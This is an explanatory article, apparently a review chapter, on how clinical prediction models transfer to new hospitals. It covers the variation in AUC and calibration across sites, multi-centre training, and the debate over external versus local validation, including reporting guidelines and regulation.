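The margin of 0.1 is calculated as if the next hospital were drawn at random from all the places where researchers have published a test. Patients in those places vary in how closely they resemble the development population. A hospital that knows how similar its own patients are to that population might be able to predict the model's performance more accurately.

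### Does it help if the patients are similar?

The registry's team had earlier sorted 1,702 validations by how closely the new patients resembled the development patients. Clinicians compared the care setting, eligibility rules, treatments, time period, and length of follow-up. The team expressed each change in AUC as a share of the amount by which the original AUC exceeded 0.5. The last two columns of the table apply those changes to a model with the median AUC in development data, 0.77.

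| Populations | Validations | Median change | Typical new AUC | Middle half of new AUCs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closely related | 123 | −3.7% | 0.76 | 0.73 to 0.78 |
| Related | 862 | −9.0% | 0.75 | 0.70 to 0.78 |
| Distantly related | 717 | −17.2% | 0.72 | 0.66 to 0.77 |

Models perform worse in patients who are less similar to those they were developed on, and their performance in those patients is also harder to predict. But results in similar and dissimilar populations overlap a lot. A quarter of the models tested in distantly related populations did at least as well as in their development data.

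Differences between patients may not explain the whole pattern. The closely related group includes tests on later or otherwise separate portions of the developers' own data, and AUCs were 9.8% higher when reported in the same paper as the model. After the team adjusted for such features, the disadvantage of distantly related populations shrank from 15.6% to 9.8% (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 18.8%).

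These results don't show whether the models were wrong for the new patients or whether those patients were more like one another. Researchers need individual patient records to tell the difference. In *Clinical Prediction Models for Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease*, Gulati, Brazil and colleagues (2021) used such records from four large American trials to test 63 models. The median AUC was 0.67 in related populations and 0.60 in distantly related ones, and the median calibration slopes were 0.69 and 0.58.

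They also calculated the benchmark AUC that each model would have had if its predictions had been right for the trial's patients. In related populations, the models lost 42% of their margin above 0.5, about two-thirds of it because of case mix. In distantly related populations, they lost 67%, about half of it because of case mix. Case mix therefore accounted for a loss of roughly 28% of the margin in related populations and 33% in distantly related ones, while wrong predictions accounted for about 14% and 33%. Most of the extra loss in distantly related populations came from the models being wrong for those patients.

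Estimates of this split are rough, though. For the 104 cardiovascular models that did worse in trial patients, Van Calster and colleagues attribute about a third of the fall in AUC to case mix. Van Leeuwen and colleagues, several of whom helped test those models, attribute about half of it to case mix.

### Predicted risks are harder to forecast

Calibration usually varies more between places than discrimination does. The COVID-19 model that researchers tested in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries is a good example. Developed in China by Wang and colleagues, it uses only three predictors: age, a history of high blood pressure and a history of heart disease. de Jong, Rousset and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*, tested it together with seven other models and scores. These are the results for the Wang model:

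| | Pooled value | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| O:E ratio | 0.65 | 0.23 to 1.89 |
| Calibration slope | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.66 |

The top of the range for the O:E ratio is eight times the bottom. The reason is easy to see in the data. In one Brazilian hospital 4% of the patients died, and in one Chinese hospital 47% did, although their average ages were 56 and 59. No formula based on age and two diagnoses could account for that. (The developers had not published the model's constant, so de Jong and colleagues had to approximate it. An error there would push all the O:E ratios in the same direction, but it wouldn't explain why they differ so much.)

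A model that is well calibrated on average can still be badly wrong in the next population. Another of the models, by Xie and colleagues, had a pooled O:E ratio of 0.96, very close to the ideal of 1. Its prediction interval was 0.21 to 4.28, so in the next hospital it might predict nearly five times as many deaths as actually occur, or less than a quarter as many.

The calibration slope is more useful to a doctor in a country that did not take part. Its whole prediction interval is below 1, so the Wang model's predictions are very likely to be too extreme there as well. Results from elsewhere predict performance in the next population well when they are consistent, even if they all show the same fault.

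In *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026), Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues asked whether similarity between populations predicts calibration, which they measured as the average gap between predicted and observed risk. They used records of patients who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver, at six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan. They built models to predict recurrence within five years from each hospital's patients and tested them on patients from the other hospitals.

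Five of the hospitals had patients treated with surgery alone. These are the results for the models built at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore:

| Tested in | Free of recurrence at five years (Baltimore: 22%) | Average error in predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Yokohama | 24% | Under 10 points |
| Rotterdam | 25% | Under 10 points |
| Graz, Austria | 62% | Nearly 35 points |

Testing these models only in Yokohama and Rotterdam would have produced two successful validations on two continents and no sign that the models would fail in Graz. Geography was a poor guide to how similar the patients were. In Cleveland, 54% of patients were free of recurrence, so by this measure Baltimore was much more like Yokohama than like another American hospital.

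Bertsimas and colleagues measured how much each pair of hospitals differed in predictors and outcomes combined. The rank correlation between this difference and the calibration error was 0.61 for surgery alone and 0.74 for surgery with chemotherapy, where 1 would mean that the two always rose together. Comparing only the hospitals' five-year results worked at least as well, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.74. The 20 pairs behind each correlation come from only five hospitals, so the evidence is weaker than the small p-values suggest.

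The finding also partly follows from the difference in outcome rates. Recurrence or death was about 40 percentage points more common in Baltimore than in Graz. Unless the predictors explain that difference, a model from Baltimore will overestimate average risk in Graz by about that much, and the seven predictors here evidently explained little of it. A hospital that knows its own recurrence rate can choose a model from a similar hospital, as Bertsimas and colleagues suggest. It could also use that rate to correct the constant term of a model from any hospital, which would remove much of the same error.

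### Does training on several hospitals narrow the spread?

A model trained on several hospitals' records should rely less on any one hospital's practices. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, tested this with neural networks and more than 300,000 intensive care stays. The records came from one Dutch, one Swiss and two American databases. Of the American databases, eICU covers 208 hospitals and MIMIC covers a single hospital in Boston.

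Networks trained on one database sometimes did much worse in another. The largest fall in AUC was 0.21, for a model of kidney injury that went from the Dutch data to eICU. Rockenschaub and colleagues then trained networks on three databases at a time and tested them in the fourth:

| AUC in the database left out | Dutch | Swiss | eICU | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.819 | 0.791 | 0.827 | 0.833 |
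| Kidney injury | 0.856 | 0.683 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Sepsis | 0.742 | 0.746 | 0.711 | 0.787 |

The networks trained on combined databases mostly did about as well as the best of those trained on a single database. This is useful because nobody knows in advance which single database will suit a new hospital best. Combining databases makes bad results less likely, but performance still varied between populations. The AUC for kidney injury ranged from 0.68 to 0.86. In Swiss patients, the combined network had an AUC of only 0.68, while a network trained on Swiss data reached 0.83. The combined networks also often overestimated risk.

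None of the five training methods designed to find patterns common to all hospitals was consistently better than ordinary training on the combined data. One of them raised the AUC for kidney injury in the Swiss database from 0.683 to 0.754 but lowered it in each of the other three.

A model's performance at a new hospital seems to depend on whether the training data include a similar one. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier researchers, who worked only within eICU, found hardly any loss of performance between American regions, because almost every one of its 208 hospitals closely resembles another. *A Multisite Super Learner for Survival Prediction with Limited Target-Site Data* (2026) supports the idea. Its method combines models from several research centres to predict dementia, giving more weight to centres whose predictors behave as they do in the target. The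 method matched or beat a single model trained on the combined data at nine of ten centres, and did best where the training data included a similar centre. But it needs a small sample from the target, and without one, ordinary training on the combined data was hard to improve on.

In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) tested how much outside data helps a hospital that has its own. They predicted 12 outcomes in intensive care patients from three American health systems. Adding the other two systems' records to a system's own raised the average AUC by only 0.002 to 0.013, depending on the type of model. Outside data helped mainly when a hospital had few patients of its own, and local models caught up after roughly 3,000 training examples.

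Generative models might narrow the spread, but the same study's comparison may have favoured them. These models learn to predict the next event in a patient's record, much as a language model predicts the next word. Their AUC fell by only 0.025 in another health system, compared with 0.077 for logistic regression and 0.079 for boosted decision trees. Burkhart and colleagues describe using the generative model to summarise each patient's record and then fitting a small regression for each outcome on each system's own training patients. If they also did this after moving a model, the generative models' predictions were fitted to local outcomes while the other models' were not, and a hospital without outcome data could not expect so small a loss.

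### Does the best model elsewhere stay the best?

Results from elsewhere can be more helpful for choosing between two models than for forecasting one model's exact AUC at a particular hospital. Suppose model A has an average AUC of 0.80 and model B has an average of 0.75, each with a standard deviation across places (τ) of 0.05. If their AUCs varied independently, B would have the higher AUC in 24% of new places. But two models for the same outcome tend to have low AUCs in the same places, for instance where the patients are very alike. If the correlation between their AUCs is 0.8, B would have the higher AUC in only 6% of new places.

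This advantage depends on testing both models in the same patients, which is often impossible. In the COVID-19 study, no dataset contained the predictors for all eight models, so de Jong and colleagues had to estimate statistically how each model would have performed in the countries where they couldn't test it.

Small differences in AUC between models are unlikely to carry over from one population to the next. Burkhart and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a set of boosted trees at Northwestern Medicine in Illinois and tested both in two other health systems. The trees did better at the University of Chicago (AUC 0.723 vs. 0.710), and the regression did better in Boston (0.716 vs. 0.707). Both gaps are within the margin of error, so neither test gave a hospital much basis for choosing between the models. *An Empirical Study of Machine Learning Robustness and Scalability* (2025)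 also reports that types of model ranked differently in two sets of emergency and intensive care data.

The ranking of two models by calibration can reverse from one population to another. Bertsimas and colleagues compared a model built in Rotterdam, where recurrence was common, with one built in Graz, where it was much less common. In Baltimore, the Rotterdam model was accurate and the Graz model underestimated risk. In Cleveland, the Graz model was accurate and the Rotterdam model overestimated risk.

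Even the Graz model, the accurate one, may not be worth using. It gave nearly everyone in Cleveland a risk between 20% and 45%. Those figures were about right, but at most treatment thresholds, using them was hardly better than treating everybody.

A model can also outperform every other imported model and still be a poor choice. Rockenschaub and colleagues' sepsis network, trained on eICU, had a slightly higher AUC in the Boston data (0.769) than in eICU (0.749), but a network trained on the Boston data reached 0.824. They recommend that anyone with enough data also train a local model, to show how much performance is lost by importing one.

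### Do heart models tell us about current AI?

The figure of 0.055 comes from models published between 1990 and early 2015 and validations found in a March 2017 search. All the models predict cardiovascular outcomes, and most are regression equations with few predictors. Nobody has a comparable registry of machine learning models that many independent teams have retested.

Large reviews of newer models don't show how one model's performance changes when it is used in a new population. *Risk prediction models for prolonged postoperative opioid use* reports a pooled AUC of 0.79 and a prediction interval of 0.51 to 0.93, but the interval is based on 35 results that mostly come from different models. *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (2026) has the same limitation. In that review, model type, kind of validation, specialty, sample size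 and year together explained only 12% of the variation in results.

Direct comparisons suggest that the modelling method matters less than one might expect. In Burkhart and colleagues' data, logistic regression and boosted trees lost almost exactly the same amount of performance when applied to a new population. For Rockenschaub and colleagues' networks, the standard deviation of the four AUCs in the table is about 0.02 for death, 0.03 for sepsis and 0.08 for kidney injury. Four databases are too few for a precise estimate, but these values lie on both sides of 0.055.

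The outcome and the setting seem to matter more. *Clinical predictive models for recurrence and survival* reviews a model for survival after throat cancer that had a narrow prediction interval, 0.68 to 0.78, after nine external validations. *International validation of a pre-transplant risk assessment tool for graft survival* reports that a Dutch model for children's kidney transplants had a ten-year AUC of 0.77 in Dutch patients but 0.63 in German and 0.60 in French patients.

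Results can differ this much within one AI system. *Dual Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer Prognostication* (2025) describes a system trained on seven research centres at a time and tested on the eighth. It was excellent at ranking patients by how soon they would decline, scoring between 0.90 and 0.97 at every centre on a measure comparable to an AUC. But a second part of the system, which estimates the starting point of each patient's decline, explained 62% of the variation between patients at one centre and 3% at another.

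A margin of at least 0.1 is therefore a sensible starting point for the AUC of a machine learning model too. There are reasons to use a wider margin for a model that takes in whole records or images, because it has more predictors that may not match and can learn more local practices. The intensive care researchers also converted their databases to a common format by hand before testing, which may not happen when a hospital installs a commercial product. A narrower margin may be right for purely diagnostic models, whose AUCs varied less than those of prognostic models in van Amsterdam's analysis.

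Some of the spread between published results probably comes from differences in when patients were treated rather than where. *ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) describes models that predict antibiotic resistance at four American medical centres. Within the same centres, testing on later patients instead of a random sample from the same years lowered the AUC by about 0.04. A hospital that compares its own old results with new ones from elsewhere should allow for this effect of time.

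There is no equivalent of the 0.055 figure for calibration, for cardiovascular models or any others. Only 53% of the validations in the Tufts registry reported any measure of calibration, and only 36% of the neurosurgery studies contained calibration results. A hospital can therefore make a reasonable guess at how far its AUC may be from the published one, but it has little evidence about how accurate the predicted risks will be, beyond examples like the COVID-19 models, whose predictions could be wrong by a factor of four or five.

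## Should external validation be required before a model is used?

Results from other places predict a hospital's own AUC only to within about 0.1, and they give a poor idea of whether the predicted risks will be right there. Many people still want a model to pass a test elsewhere before anyone uses it. Steyerberg, in *Validation in prediction research*, noted that major medical journals routinely required evidence from outside the development sample. *Utility of artificial intelligence in predicting clinical outcomes of angiographic procedures* (2026), a review of AI for X-ray-guided procedures on blood vessels, proposes an independent test as a minimum standard, ideally with data from another country, health system or technology platform. The worry is that an algorithm may have learned one hospital's coding habits instead of the disease.

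In *From bedside to bench*, Si, Collins and colleagues (2026) call external validation "essential for any tool intended for use beyond the development setting", because the link between predictors and outcome may change with the patients, the health system or how staff take measurements.

On the other side, la Roi-Teeuw, van Royen and colleagues (2024), in *Don't be misled*, argue that external validation is often neither sufficient nor required before a model is used. They generally encourage it, but say that no single design is right for every model and that a model may need several external validations or none. Sperrin and colleagues also consider it unnecessary when the development data are large and represent the target population. They add that researchers should name a population in which the model might be used before they run any validation study.

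These positions differ less than they seem to. Sperrin and colleagues exempt a model from external validation if it is used only where it was developed, while Si and colleagues require external validation for models used elsewhere. Gary Collins co-wrote both papers. Ben Van Calster and Laure Wynants, who helped write *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, also co-wrote the paper that calls external validation essential. If one Manchester hospital builds T-MACS for its own patients, both groups could accept a thorough internal validation. If a London hospital wants to use the model, both would want a test that shows how well it works there.

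Manchester should not have to wait for its model to be tested abroad before using it. The best argument for requiring such a test is that it can expose a shortcut that every local test misses. That is a good reason to run the test but a poor reason to make passing it a condition of use. A model that depends on a hospital's own infection programme would fail elsewhere but still be useful in that hospital. Passing also doesn't rule out a shortcut, since a model that detects chest tubes might pass everywhere.

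The exemption also has a weakness, because the developer usually judges whether the development data represent the target population and has an interest in concluding that they do. Sperrin and colleagues ask developers to check performance in different periods and demographic groups as part of internal validation. This helps, but it does not show how the model will perform in later patients.

### What happens when journals insist

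Van Calster and colleagues question journals that require an external validation in every paper that presents a new model. They fear that researchers will respond by reporting one favourable result from one place.

Publishing only the best of several validation results could overstate a model's performance. Suppose a model's AUC averages 0.75 and varies between places with a standard deviation of 0.05. A team that tests the model in one place will report 0.75 on average, while a team that tests the same model in five places and publishes only the best result will report about 0.81.

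Researchers can also meet the demand with a test that is too small to mean anything. Steyerberg describes a study of leukaemia whose authors built a model of relapse on 44 patients and tested it on 10 others. Three of the 10 relapsed, and the model separated them perfectly from the other seven. He simulated tests of this size and found that a model with a true AUC of 0.80 would score a perfect 1 in 15% of them and do worse than chance in 5%. He calls such validation "window-dressing". (The 10 patients came from the same dataset as the 44, so this wasn't an external validation in the usual sense, but the arithmetic is the same wherever the patients come from.)

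Some researchers declare a model validated if the confidence interval for its AUC in the new data includes the original AUC. Van Calster and colleagues say such rules have no scientific basis. This one is also easier to pass in a small study, because having fewer patients widens the interval.

Dropping the requirement wouldn't stop selective reporting, though. Teams could still pick their most flattering dataset even if no journal required validation, and some would test nothing. Public registration of the study plan seems a better remedy, since readers could then see which tests the researchers intended to run. Van Calster and colleagues, who are not asking for less validation, want developers to use data from many places and want hospitals to run a local study before they adopt a model.

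### Replacing it with local tests

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, would go further. They borrow their proposal from the way software companies run machine learning systems, where engineers monitor a model continuously and retrain it when it slips. In a hospital it would work like this:

1. The hospital tests the model on its own past records, if it has them.
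2. It runs the model silently on current patients and compares the predictions with what happens.
3. It tunes the model with the data from the silent phase.
4. It repeats the test at intervals for as long as the model is in use.

Youssef and colleagues argue that because companies sell the same model to hospitals across the United States and Europe, nobody can identify every target population in advance and test the model in each before it goes on sale. They add that many models use information about how a hospital delivers care, and they question how a model that predicts readmission could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. They also point out that a model's usefulness and fairness depend on what staff do with its predictions, which varies between hospitals even when the AUC does not.

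*Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025) reports growing calls to test models at each site before deployment. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) presents an international collaboration that promotes local evaluation.

*All models are local*, which makes the same argument at greater length, questions whether a hospital without data could rely on tests in a similar population. It argues that nobody has a validated measure of how similar two populations are, and that two hospitals with similar patients may have very different equipment and routines. It still favors a pilot phase.

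This is a sound description of what an adopting hospital should do, but it has several problems as a replacement for external validation. A hospital has to choose a model before it can test one, and it can't run a silent trial of every model on the market, so it needs results from elsewhere to draw up a shortlist. Local tests also share the hospital's own peculiarities. Later tests become hard to interpret once doctors act on the predictions, as Si and colleagues also point out. After the hospital tunes the model in step 3 on the silent-phase data from step 2, those data can no longer provide an independent test of the tuned version. The hospital then needs a second silent phase, or at least a proper correction for overfitting.

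### The small hospital's problem

The most serious practical objection to requiring external validation is that many hospitals see too few events. Steyerberg simulated tests of a model with a true AUC of 0.80 in patients, 30% of whom had the event. In 95% of the tests, the AUC fell between 0.75 and 0.85 with 100 events, and between 0.78 and 0.82 with 500. A hospital with 20 events a year would need five years to collect 100 events and 25 years to collect 500.

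If that hospital checked the model once a year, each check would have a margin of about 0.11. That is no better than what it could learn from other people's results. Suppose researchers have tested the model so widely that they know its average AUC exactly, and its true AUC varies between places with a standard deviation of 0.05. The hospital can then combine both kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Margin for the hospital's AUC |
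|---|---|
| Many tests elsewhere, no local events | ± 0.10 |
| 20 local events alone | ± 0.11 |
| 20 local events and many tests elsewhere | ± 0.07 |
| 100 local events alone | ± 0.05 |
| 100 local events and many tests elsewhere | ± 0.04 |

So for a small hospital, throwing away the outside evidence would be a real loss. For a large one it hardly matters.

Calibration, however, can be checked better with 20 local deaths than with all 24 earlier tests of the Wang COVID-19 model, at least as to whether its risks are right on average. If a model predicts 20 deaths and 20 occur, the 95% confidence interval for the O:E ratio is roughly 0.6 to 1.5, whereas the range expected for the Wang model in a new place was 0.23 to 1.89. Twenty deaths would also be enough for a rough correction of the model's constant, but not for estimating the calibration slope, since Snell and colleagues found that even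 100 or 200 events can give imprecise estimates of calibration.

Youssef and colleagues are therefore partly right that small amounts of local data can be valuable. In their example, researchers adapted a general model of patient deterioration to COVID-19 with data from the first few weeks of the pandemic. But a small hospital should use its few events to check the average risk and take its estimate of the AUC mostly from elsewhere.

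### What researchers do in practice

Alpers and Westphal (2026), in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, searched the PubMed database for papers that develop or validate clinical prediction models. They found 33 from 2001 and 4,354 from 2025. One of the 2001 abstracts (3.0%) and 604 of the 2025 abstracts (13.9%) described an external validation. The 2025 share was the highest of any year.

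A computer counted these abstracts by keyword, so the figures are rough. Alpers and Westphal also read 90 of the flagged papers in full, all from 2021:

| What the paper contained | Papers |
|---|---|
| An external validation, with a specific account of what kind of transfer it tested | 50 (55.6%) |
| An external validation, described only vaguely | 23 (25.6%) |
| No external validation, only a mention of it as future work | 17 (18.9%) |

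If the same share of false hits applied in 2025, the true figure would be nearer 11% than 14%. However, the search could have missed an unknown number of validations that the abstracts didn't mention. The share of models that ever get an external validation may also be higher, because another team may publish one years later.

Of the 90 papers, 33 tested a model at another site, 20 in another care setting or kind of population, and 18 in a later period. Some did several of these at once. Papers that tested three or more kinds of transfer always tested them together, so readers couldn't tell whether any drop in performance was due to the place, the period or the patients. Fifty-one papers said that further validation was needed, but 27 of those didn't say what kind.

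External validation is similarly uncommon in the narrower field of lung complications around surgery. Lee, In and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, reviewed 59 papers on models of these complications and found that only nine (15.3%) reported a validation with another institution's data. They consider such validation the gold standard for judging whether a model generalises, but they expect models to reach patients sooner if hospitals build or adapt their own than if everyone waits for one that works everywhere.

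### Saying what a validation estimates

Alpers and Westphal think the vagueness is a large part of the problem, and they borrow a remedy from clinical trials. Trial statisticians write down the estimand, which is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, before they choose a method. For a prediction model, Alpers and Westphal divide this description into six parts. They illustrate it with the International Stroke Trial, which recruited 19,435 patients in 36 countries between 1991 and 1996:

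| Part | In the stroke example |
|---|---|
| Prediction task | Death within 14 days, predicted from 21 facts such as age and blood pressure |
| Model or algorithm | A random forest (a combination of many decision trees), with no competitor |
| Performance criteria | AUC and average calibration error |
| Clinical context | Use in a European country that supplied no training data |
| Patient population | People with a suspected ischaemic stroke whose symptoms began less than 48 hours earlier |
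| Technical requirements | At least 100 training patients, at least 5% of them with the outcome and 5% without; no missing predictors when the model is used |

The first three parts should be the same in development and in use. The last three may differ, so researchers describe them separately for the training data and for the patients who will get predictions. They also state how these patients must be related to the training data, here "from another country", which determines how to divide the data.

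Researchers fill in the six parts twice, once for the intended use and once for the study they can carry out. The differences between the two versions are the validation gap. One difference in the stroke example is that the trial assigned aspirin and heparin at random, while doctors using the model would choose treatments to suit the patient, perhaps after seeing the prediction.

The T-MACS validation study in Brisbane and New Zealand differs from a Manchester hospital in clinical context and patient population, as expected. It also differs in the prediction task, which is supposed to stay fixed, because the researchers had to substitute two predictors and compared the predictions with a narrower outcome. The study therefore partly measured how a slightly different model performed on a slightly different task.

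For the stroke analysis, Alpers and Westphal used the five countries with the most patients: the United Kingdom, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Poland. They set one country aside and built five models on the other four by cross-validation. They tested each model on held-out patients from those four countries and on the patients from the fifth. They repeated this with each country set aside in turn. Because both tests used the same models, the difference between the two AUCs measures the effect of moving to a new country.

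On average, the AUC fell by only 0.012 in a new country (95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.051 to a rise of 0.028), but the countries differed considerably. In a second analysis, Alpers and Westphal estimated that a model trained on 5,000 patients would have an AUC of 0.78 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.83) in the countries that supplied the data and 0.77 (0.67 to 0.88) in a new country. Moving the model hardly changed the expected AUC but roughly doubled the uncertainty about it. A hospital in a sixth country should care more about that uncertainty than about the small average drop.

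The move was probably easier in the trial than it would be in practice, since all the hospitals followed one protocol and recorded the same facts in the same way. Alpers and Westphal also acknowledge that the framework describes a validation gap in words but doesn't measure how much the gap matters.

### What the rules ask for

Reporting guidelines such as TRIPOD+AI did not make external validation mandatory, although *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology* (2026) states that they did. Collins and colleagues write that TRIPOD+AI "does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a prediction model". It lists 27 things to report. Researchers should describe the target population and the model's purpose, explain why they chose their data and how representative the data are, and identify any differences between the development and evaluation data in setting, eligibility, outcome and predictors.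 According to the glossary, evaluation data should represent the people for whom the model is meant, but a researcher can comply fully with TRIPOD+AI without data from another place.

PROBAST+AI, the tool for judging the quality of prediction studies, has six items on applicability, three for a model's development and three for its evaluation. They cover the participants and data sources, the predictors, and the outcome. For each item, reviewers judge whether the study matches their intended use of the model, so the same study can get different ratings. A reviewer interested in Australian emergency departments would have little concern about the Brisbane study's patients, but one interested in Manchester should have a lot. Here too, the standard is a match with the intended patients, and testing a model in a distant population does not in itself improve the rating.

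Regulators usually treat these tools as medical devices, and a device's class affects how much evidence its maker must supply. Si and colleagues show how much the requirements vary. A web calculator for ten-year heart risk would probably fall into the lowest class in Great Britain and a higher one in the European Union, and it might not be regulated as a device at all in the United States. An automatic sepsis alert would face substantial requirements in all three.

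In the European Union, Article 10 of the AI Act will add rules on data for high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need outside certification. Training and testing data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, and must take account of the geographical, behavioural and functional setting in which people will use it. A company selling a model to French hospitals would find it hard to comply if it had tested the model only in Brisbane. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these rules to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so developers should check which date is in force.

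In draft guidance on AI-enabled devices published in January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that makers test a device on data that represent its intended patients and are independent of the training data. In 2021, the FDA and the British and Canadian regulators issued a set of principles that list the site where the data come from among the things that can compromise this independence. That is the closest any of these rules comes to recommending data from another place, and doctors there should still be potential users of the device.

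A general requirement for external validation would thus be both too strict and too lax. It would hold up a model that a hospital had built and carefully tested for its own patients, and it would let through a model whose only test was in patients unlike the ones who will get the predictions. It makes more sense to ask for evidence that fits the decision:

| Who is asking | Target population | Evidence that answers the question |
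|---|---|---|
| Developer of a model for one hospital | That hospital's future patients | Thorough internal validation, then a silent test on new patients |
| Developer of a model for many hospitals | Patients in all those hospitals | Tests in several of them, with the spread of results as well as the average |
| Large adopting hospital | Its own current patients | A test on its own recent records, a silent test, and repeats at intervals |
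| Small adopting hospital | Its own current patients | Its own O:E ratio, combined with AUCs from hospitals like it |
| Regulator | The patients named in the device's intended purpose | Tests on independent data that represent them, and a plan for monitoring |
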